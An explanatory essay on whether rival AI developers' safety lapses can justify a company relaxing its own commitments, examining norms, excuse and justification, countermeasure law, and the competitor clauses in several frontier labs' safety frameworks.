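# When a Rival Breaks First: Do Competitors' Lapses Excuse AI Developers Who Relax Their Own Safety Commitments?

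## What does it mean for a rival's breach to excuse one's own?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Many have published promises about how they will test their models, protect them against theft and misuse, and hold them back if they prove too dangerous. Most of these promises are voluntary, and keeping them takes time and money. Because the companies compete, a developer that keeps its promises when its rivals don't may lose customers or the technical lead to a less careful one. When one company does less than it promised, the others therefore have an argument for doing less too. How good that argument is depends on exactly what they are claiming.

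*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists four labs as the biggest: Anthropic, maker of Claude; OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, maker of Gemini; and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), maker of Grok. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have also published safety promises.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, safeguards, disclosure, or pausing development or release. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as misuse filters, limits on access and protection against theft. Developers usually gather these promises in a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each requires. The first framework appeared in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025 in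 its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development, though Anthropic has since revised its framework.

The if-then commitment is at the core of most frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. In its main example, a model could coach someone with a college education but no relevant expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a better than 10 percent chance of success. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such help. It must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the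 trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

The "if" in this example concerns only the developer's own model, so the promise is a unilateral commitment, one that holds whatever other companies do. A conditional commitment holds only if others behave in a stated way. The Carnegie Endowment suggested that early voluntary promises could contain an "escape clause" in case a developer outside the arrangement is close to pulling ahead, and some companies have since written competitor clauses.

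### Norms, reciprocity and the matching move

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct whose breach draws disapproval, whether or not the law requires that conduct. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* explains why norms can be fragile. People need them where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. Two AI companies might both prefer a world where both run slow safety tests to one where neither does, yet each might profit most by skipping the tests while the other runs them. A norm can keep such companies running the tests, but only while each expects enough others to comply. When that expectation fails, Bicchieri argues, people go back to pursuing their own interest. She imagines asking a habitually truthful person whether they would stay truthful in a world of systematic liars. The person may discover that their honesty always depended on other people's.

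Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral rules, which do not necessarily depend on what people expect others to do. Much of the disagreement about AI companies is over which of the two applies. A competitor's conduct matters a great deal if withholding a model that could help someone kill thousands of people is a cooperative arrangement among firms, but it has little bearing if withholding the model is a moral requirement.

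Even on the cooperative view, one breach need not end a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes two beliefs that support compliance: that others follow the norm, and that others think people ought to follow it. A breach weakens the first belief, but the second may survive if people loudly condemn the breach.

Reciprocity means treating others as they have treated you, and negative reciprocity means answering harmful or uncooperative conduct in kind. Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. A developer makes a matching move when it relaxes its own commitment after a rival has relaxed or broken a similar one. It then risks an audience cost, which is the support or trust an organisation loses when it goes back on a public promise. A developer that cites its rival's conduct as an excuse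 is asking its audience to hold the broken promise against it less, or not at all.

### Excuse and justification

A developer that cites a rival's breach may be asking to be excused or claiming that it was justified. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (Green, 1991) treats an act as excusable if people still think it impermissible but withhold blame because of something like incapacity or ignorance, and as justified if the person who performs it deserves no blame in the first place. Unlike a developer that claims justification, one that asks to be excused concedes that it should have kept its promise. It may still owe an explanation or some repair.

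Competitive pressure fits Green's examples of an excuse poorly, because a company that lowers its safeguards after deliberating is neither incapable nor ignorant. The nearest ordinary excuse is duress, which requires a serious threat. The company therefore usually needs a justification, even though people speak loosely of a rival's breach "excusing" it. De George, in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, a reply to Green, doubts that one is often available. He notes that children try the "everybody's doing it" argument on their parents without success, and that business people use it to defend bribes.

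Green thinks the argument sometimes works. But "they did it first" covers at least five different arguments, and each needs different facts.

The simplest justification is retribution, the idea that the rival broke the rule and deserves to suffer for it. This works only if the rival actually broke a commitment and the response harms the rival. Under international law, a state may not break an obligation in order to punish another state for breaking one first. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafted the rules, permits "countermeasures" only to induce the wrongdoer to stop and make amends. These rules bind states, not companies, but they are a useful comparison because they spell out conditions that corporate statements tend to leave vague.

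A company may instead argue that it is restoring fair competition, because the rival gained time or money by breaking a commitment and matching the breach cancels that gain. This argument works only if the rival gained a real advantage from the breach itself, and not from better engineering or a larger budget. The response must also be proportionate. For example, a rival's decision to shorten its testing by two weeks does not justify dropping protection against theft.

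Deterrence is a forward-looking reason for a developer to relax its own safeguards. The aim is to stop the rival from gaining by its breach so that it returns to its promise, or to discourage other companies from doing the same. For the rival to return, it has to notice the response, lose something by it, and believe that the developer will restore its safeguards if the rival does. The International Law Commission requires a state to demand compliance and offer to negotiate before it acts, and to choose, as far as possible, measures it can reverse. A developer serious about deterrence would presumably do something similar by naming the breach and saying what would lead it to restore its commitment. A developer that relaxes a commitment quietly and sets no terms for restoring it hardly deters anyone. Some moves can't be reversed on any terms, since a company that publishes a model's weights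 cannot recall the copies.

Self-protection is the argument that companies have most reason to make. Green traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who thought a person need not obey rules that nobody else obeys if obeying would bring "certain ruin". Under Green's own version, the company must face harm that it cannot avoid in some less objectionable way. Going out of business would count, but slower growth is much less serious than ruin. AI developers can also argue on altruistic grounds that if the careful company falls behind, a careless one will shape the technology and everyone will be worse off. Green allows for this kind of reasoning too, but compares it to that of Jewish council members in German-occupied areas, who frequently argued that their cooperation would prevent still worse suffering. Green accepts the logic of their argument but observes that they usually turned out to be wrong about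 the facts. For an AI company, the relevant facts are whether it really is more careful than its rival and whether its staying ahead makes anyone safer.

The last argument is futility. If a rival already offers the dangerous capability to anyone who wants it, one more company's restraint protects nobody. Green quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier, who made the general point that the only reason to refrain is to avert the bad consequences, so if nobody can avert them, there is no reason to make the sacrifice. The futility argument holds only if the rival's model gives the same help to the same people, so that a second release adds nothing, and if that release has no effect on what other companies do next. Green challenges the second condition most strongly, asking what would happen if everyone knew of the conduct and treated it as a public rule.

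These arguments also differ on when a company should restore its safeguards. A company that believes in deterrence should do so as soon as the rival restores its own, while one that believes restraint is futile has no reason to until the rival's model is out of circulation, which may never happen.

### A breach that has happened and a breach that someone expects

Retribution, a level playing field and deterrence all require that a rival has already broken a commitment. Self-protection doesn't, because a company can fear being overtaken by a rival that will probably break its promise next year, or by one that never made a promise.

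The argument made in September 2026 was forward-looking in this way. Berkowitz reports that the leaders of all four big labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, because beyond that point projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He was forecasting what developers outside the arrangement would do, not accusing anyone of breaking a commitment.

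According to the International Law Commission, a state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act that has already occurred, and a state that misjudges whether one occurred "acts at its peril" and may itself be in the wrong. There are good reasons to be at least as wary with AI companies. It is easy and convenient for a company to predict that its rivals will behave badly. The prediction can also help make itself true, because norms rest on expectations, and a company that announces it expects others to defect gives them a reason to do so. Even a past breach can be hard to establish. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

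The forecast still matters, because if falling behind were irreversible, a developer that waited for proof would act too late. This is the best argument for acting early, and its strength depends on how reliable the forecast is and how permanent the loss would be.

### Who gets hurt

Ordinary retaliation harms the party that broke the rule. If a country retaliates with tariffs, for example, the rule-breaker's exporters lose sales. But if an AI developer responds to a rival's breach by loosening the filters that stop its own model from giving weapons advice, it endangers anyone who might be near the weapon. The rival loses a commercial edge at most, and its staff are in no more danger than anyone else.

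Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist James Coleman held that norms emerge to regulate conduct whose costs fall on others. If safety norms exist to protect outsiders, it is hard to see how one company's breach could cancel what another company owes them.

The law of countermeasures reaches the same result. A state may withhold only what it owes the wrongdoer, and its obligations to third states stay in force. The commentary in the United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* describes *Corn Products International v. Mexico*, in which Mexico defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal rejected the defence because the investors who brought the claim held rights of their own, which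 a dispute between the two governments could not take away. Mexico had in any case not established an American breach. Treaty law has a similar exception. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) reproduces, sets out what states may do when another party seriously breaches a treaty, but exempts provisions that protect human beings in treaties of a humanitarian character.

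One defence of matching moves is stronger in law than as a moral argument. Countermeasures may lawfully have side effects, and a company that goes bankrupt because two states suspended a trade agreement cannot complain if nobody had promised it anything. Perhaps the public has no right to a voluntary safeguard either, and legally this may sometimes be correct. But the developer made its promise in public and about the public's safety. The harm to outsiders is also not a side effect in the same sense, since the safeguard's purpose was to protect them.

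The arguments from retribution and a level playing field are much weaker when outsiders bear the harm, because they concern what competitors owe one another. The deterrence argument works only if exposing the public to risk for a while would make it safer later. The altruistic form of self-protection and the futility argument are stronger because they at least concern the people at risk, but both depend on factual claims that could be false.

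### Who judges the company

The public can stop buying a product and push legislators to act. Berkowitz describes American lawmakers discovering, weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, that cracking down on AI could win votes.

Informed observers, such as researchers, evaluators and journalists, can find breaches that customers would miss. In July 2026 an outside review concluded that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Observers can also say in advance how they will interpret a broken promise. When the labs endorsed a slower pace that September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, it would show that their endorsement was a bid for favourable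 regulation or an election-season ploy.

Employees know more than either group and can withhold their work, which a lab needs. They can object internally, resign, or take their concerns to the authorities. Bengio and colleagues note that some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers because so much AI development happens out of public view.

Regulators can investigate and penalise a company where the law allows it. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, so a voluntary promise can become legally binding. The federal government has so far preferred self-regulation. In September 2026, six developers signed a White House safety pact, which Duball presents as part of that approach in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

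Courts act only when someone brings a case. They can then compel evidence, decide whether a promise bound the company, and order it to pay or to change its conduct. A judge who finds the competitive pressure understandable must still decide whether the law recognises it as a defence.

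## What do company policies say about rivals' conduct?

At least six frontier developers take competitors into account in their safety frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. They found competitor clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with such a clause may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

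None of the six companies requires a rival to have broken a promise before its clause applies. A rival that never published a framework can trigger the clause as easily as one that abandoned its framework, so the companies are not claiming to punish anybody. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two that gave reasons, relied on the futility argument. Williams and colleagues noted that no framework openly mentioned the fear of falling behind, although safeguards take time and money. Anthropic added that fear to its policy four months later.

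The usual name for this kind of comparison is marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The baseline could be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Unlike the 2023 baseline, which is fixed, a competitor baseline rises as competitors release stronger models, so a company that uses it can report the same small marginal risk year after year while its own models grow more dangerous.

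### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's original 2023 framework had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, in a version that covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels within each area. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

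Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. It may do so only if it meets several conditions.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the event has occurred, so a forecast that a rival will behave badly isn't enough. A model that a rival has built and kept in-house also counts, though it is hard to see how OpenAI could rigorously confirm much about one. According to Williams and colleagues, companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would carry out such checks.

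OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". This condition protects the public most directly, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

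The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is not very demanding when the rival is careless, and it becomes less so as the rival's safeguards weaken. Suppose the rival's filters block half of all requests for help with biological weapons and OpenAI's block 95 percent. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival, though the condition on overall risk might forbid such a drop.

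The clause usefully limits OpenAI to adjusting safeguards in the capability area where the rival fell short, so another company's weak protection against biological misuse gives OpenAI no reason to relax on cybersecurity. But unlike a state taking countermeasures, OpenAI doesn't have to call on the rival to comply first, and it hasn't promised to restore its own safeguards if the rival later fixes theirs.

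Rivals' conduct can affect OpenAI's decisions in a second, less visible way. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. In every such assessment, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the dangerous models that other companies have released and the public evidence about how they protect them. The duties to announce an adjustment and to stay ahead of the rival apply only under the competitor clause. If the group found a model's safeguards sufficient partly because similar models were already on the market, OpenAI could therefore treat this as a routine finding. The main check would be its general promise to publish the reasoning behind major releases, though it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

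Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. It seems to have stayed in force since. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page showed no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

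OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had changed its practice by then, though. It had paused some training for two weeks and delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections.

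OpenAI did not point to competitors when it released Astra, though the release was an obvious occasion to do so. It based its case on its own safeguards, both in the announcement and in *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day. This is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave under pressure, since it did not claim that any rival had met the clause's conditions.

### Anthropic's clause before 2026

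Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a competitor clause with a very high threshold. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and then only in consultation with governmental authorities. The policy's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. An ordinary competitor with sloppy testing would not have come close to meeting this threshold. The clause was meant for defence, since Anthropic would have been building a more powerful model to stop the bad actor.

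In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its capability thresholds without "equivalent" protections. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and no catastrophe had to be imminent. Instead of consulting governments, Anthropic now promised to press the United States government to regulate in order to bring the total risk down to an acceptable level. It justified the clause by arguing that it would add little to the risk in such a case.

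Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one included the words "on track to", so Anthropic could have acted on a prediction, before the rival had built anything dangerous. Williams and colleagues also report no condition that Anthropic remain more protective than the rival. But the promise to seek regulation went further towards fixing the underlying problem than anything in OpenAI's clause, since rules that bound every developer would have removed the reason for lowering safeguards.

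The introduction to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. The competitor clause was in a footnote, so few readers would have guessed from the opening lines how conditional the policy was. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a later GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund call it an "escape clause" and point out that it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. They add that many people nevertheless took the promise to pause as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

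### Version 3.0 and the three scenarios

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally because of a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation has "not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

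The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI show that not even teams backed by the most capable states could use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly RAND Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's own plan for the same models consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its internal development work, alignment assessments, better testing of its defences, and public reports with outside review. These are mostly actions, while the recommendation sets a level of safety, and a company could complete a security research project without reaching that level.

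Appendix A of the policy connects the two lists through three named scenarios in which competitors' conduct or progress would commit Anthropic to do more than its own plan requires.

In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, the company has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic needs clear evidence of a lead before this obligation applies, but the obligation ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

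The "Competitors have strong safety measures" commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models, or with such models coming soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then reduce overall risk at least as much as these competitors do, as far as it can tell, and delay its own models until it can. Because the condition covers all such competitors, one company's negligence would release Anthropic from this commitment even if three others protected their models superbly.

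If Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, "general upleveling" requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match or beat that safeguard. The requirement applies to models of any capability. But Anthropic doesn't have to delay anything while it catches up, and it has no obligation if the safeguard would cost it much more than it cost the competitor.

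None of these scenarios covers the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which several companies are roughly level and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic follows its own plan, which sets a minimum level of protection for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections (the name comes from its earlier system of AI Safety Levels), which include filters that screen requests and answers, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft. This minimum applies however badly a rival behaves, which makes it firmer than OpenAI's.

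Above the floor, Anthropic may still go ahead with a risky model because other companies' models are just as risky, but it must explain why in a Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals, the report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and how it used that comparison in its reasoning. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and Anthropic's efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

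Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

### The reversed starting point

Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of safeguards, which the company would lower only if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from a lower level, and Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

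If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the change in policy might make little difference. Under either policy, it would end up with strong safeguards if its rivals were careful and could end up with weaker ones if they were careless. The policies differ when Anthropic doesn't know. Under the old policy, if it couldn't establish whether a competitor's protections were equivalent, it had no ground for using the exception, so its high safeguards stayed in place. Under the new one, the same uncertainty leaves it without strong evidence that a scenario applies, so its lower safeguards stay in place. Anthropic writes in Appendix A that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

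The reversal affects future safeguards, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing ones. They also count the explicitly unilateral promises as a modest gain, because the old escape clause could have applied to every commitment.

### What changed by version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. The conditions and commitments in the three scenarios stayed the same, but Anthropic added a passage on pausing and redefined "highly capable", a term that two of the scenarios depend on.

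Anthropic added the passage on pausing in version 3.1, after readers had found the original unclear. It explained that it had always been free to pause when it saw fit and was now stating this more clearly. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

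In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By version 3.4, there were two ways to qualify. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research.

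Doubling the pace of progress takes more than twice a normal year's gain because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. Fitting two such years of progress into one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also addressed the case where AI tools speed up progress but other obstacles slow it, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, even if it estimated that progress would be far slower without the tools. AI could therefore contribute a great deal to AI research before either scenario with a duty to delay took effect.

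The remaining revisions affect who can check Anthropic's reasoning. Since version 3.2, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, including any argument in it about competitors. Anthropic previously shared unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since version 3.4, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the other staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version.

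### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no clause about competitors. In the second version, from February 2025, the company wrote that whether it followed its own protocols could depend on whether other organisations in the field did something similar. This was the broadest wording any company used, because the condition applied to the whole framework. Williams and colleagues report that Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025.

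That September version retained a narrower provision, under which Google DeepMind may adjust a model's security level if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". The futility argument is fairly convincing here, because security in this sense protects a model from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is easy to get elsewhere. The argument would be less convincing as a reason to remove filters from a popular product.

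After a model crosses a danger threshold and safeguards become due, OpenAI's clause allows an exception that may reduce them because of a rival's conduct. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks in February 2025, consider other models earlier, when they decide how dangerous their own models are.

Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a given threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this test would keep Meta's model below the threshold if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model gives over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift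 beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". Amazon's policy doesn't mention competitors' models, though they could count as tools.

Wording like this is vaguer than OpenAI's clause and could have a larger effect. A company that applies an exception has to admit that its model is dangerous and that it is doing less about the danger than it promised. If the comparison with rivals is part of the threshold, the company can conclude that its model was never dangerous enough for the promise to apply, and nobody would see it relax a commitment.

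A fixed baseline avoids this problem. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks whether a model could replace experts whom a team developing novel chemical or biological weapons would otherwise have to recruit. "Otherwise" means in a world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's release in 2026 does not change Anthropic's threshold.

### One case under different clauses

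Suppose a rival releases the weights of a model that can help amateurs make a known biological weapon. Users can easily remove its filters, and it is about as capable as other developers' models. After confirming the facts, OpenAI could weaken its biological safeguards if it announced the change, remained more protective than the rival and judged that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind could reduce its protection against theft for a comparable model. Meta could conclude that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack.

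Anthropic's options for responding to a rival's careless release have changed over time. In 2023, it would have had to keep its safeguards, because a careless release falls well short of an imminent global catastrophe. In 2025, it could have lowered them and lobbied for regulation. Since February 2026, it has had to keep its ASL-3 protections, but the rival's carelessness could free it from a duty to match stronger safeguards elsewhere in the industry.

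No company is known to have publicly relied on one of these clauses to lower a safeguard. This is weak evidence that the clauses go unused, because only OpenAI has a clear duty to announce an adjustment, and Anthropic must explain itself only when it judges industry-wide risk to be high. A company that compares itself with rivals while setting its thresholds might do so regularly without any outsider noticing.

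The table gives OpenAI's version of April 2025, Anthropic's of July 2026, and the other four companies' versions as they stood in October 2025.

| Company | Trigger | Who decides | Duty to announce | Floor | Known public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Yes | More protective than the rival | None |
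| Anthropic | Safeguards rise if it leads, if all relevant competitors are safe, or if one has a better safeguard at similar cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | In Risk Reports, if industry-wide risk is high and the comparison helps justify going ahead | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons | None |
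| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models have weaker security | The company | None known | None known | None |
| Meta | The threat scenario could occur without Meta's model | The company | None known | None known | None |
| Microsoft | Open-weights models or other tools already give similar help | The company | None known | None known | None |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | The company | None known | None known | None |

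## Does matching a rival leave total risk unchanged?

If the futility argument that OpenAI and Anthropic gave for their competitor clauses is right, the public loses nothing when a second company relaxes its safeguards to match a rival, and most of the moral objections to doing so fail.

Suppose anyone can download a free model that coaches amateurs through making a known chemical weapon. Another company spends months building filters so that its equally capable model refuses the same requests. An attacker who meets a refusal downloads the free model instead. The filters also block some chemistry students with ordinary questions, and the engineers who maintain them could be doing useful safety work instead.

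*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models with published weights, on the grounds that a release that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Even Williams and colleagues, who criticise the companies' use of the argument, find it intuitively reasonable. They draw a parallel with biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several already hold may add relatively little risk, though such laboratories face much stricter oversight than AI developers.

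### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's other argument is that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. A company can make this argument while admitting that its own models add risk, as long as it believes the world is safer with the company at the front than without it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from February 2026. Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them raise money and recruit. Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alarm anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed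 a low risk of helping novices make weapons. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a developer that paused would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted governments to act. Nobody has tested their prediction or Karnofsky's. His was explicitly about the political environment of early 2026, and seven months later the leaders of all four big labs endorsed a slower pace. He also accepts that pausing alone could become the right choice, and objects mainly to promising it in advance.

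The length of the pause matters a great deal. Karnofsky was thinking of the security that Anthropic's old policy seemed to require for its most advanced future models, which might have meant stopping for years. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in 2026 was a much smaller sacrifice. A company afraid of falling behind can also keep training new models without weakening the filters on the ones it sells. Filters cost money and annoy customers, but using them doesn't let a rival take the lead as a pause of several years would. Anthropic's new policy reflects this difference, since it drops the promise to pause but keeps the ASL-3 protections.

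### Three things a company has to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a company must establish three things before it can say that matching a rival adds no meaningful risk. It must show that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

Companies find the first of these hard even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. What a company knows about a rival's model often comes from the rival's own announcements, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have occasionally collaborated on evaluations, and anyone can test a model that is on sale. But neither helps much with models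 that a rival is still training or uses only internally, which Karnofsky describes as especially hard to assess.

Safeguards are harder to see than capabilities. A tester who gets weapons advice from a rival's chatbot learns that one filter failed, but not whether the rival would have spotted the conversation and closed the account. Companies keep some protections confidential for security reasons, and two companies can use different techniques to reach the same level of protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which makes them unlikely to be able to measure a rival's.

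The judgement about total risk is the vaguest of the three. The company has to decide how large an increase would be "meaningful" (OpenAI's word) or would no longer be "small" (Anthropic's), and then which safeguards it can reduce, and how far, without exceeding that limit. Uncertainty also accumulates across the three judgements. If they are independent and the company is 80 percent confident in each, it should be only about 51 percent confident that all three are right.

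Competition pushes companies towards mistakes that endanger the public, because mistakes that make a company too cautious cost it money. Karnofsky describes a similar pressure inside Anthropic, where the old policy could have forced a pause if the company found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund see the same problem with escape clauses, because a company that may proceed only if its added risk is small has an incentive to argue that it is small.

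### When attackers have another model to use

Suppose the company is right in its first two judgements, that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that it is less protected. Whether matching the rival increases misuse then depends on how attackers choose their tools. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for the risk to stay the same.

Matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them. Many may not, because information about a model's dangerous abilities isn't always public. An attacker who has never heard of the riskiest model will probably try a famous one, and is more likely to succeed if its maker has relaxed the filters.

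The futility argument also requires that switching to a rival's model be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but moving from a commercial product to an open-weights model can take computing power and technical skill. A rival that serves its model through its own website can soon repair the filters, so a developer's decision to match it may outlast the lapse that prompted it. Nobody can recall published weights, so an open model is the best evidence that restraint is futile, but it may also be harder for an amateur to run.

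Finally, matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged only if an attacker gains nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models have different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it. In that case, the second company, by relaxing its filters, would give the attacker help that the first model could not.

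These conditions can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm an open model could cause later, because users can train it further and weaken its protections. Two models that give attackers the same help at release may give them quite different help months later.

### Accidents and loss of control

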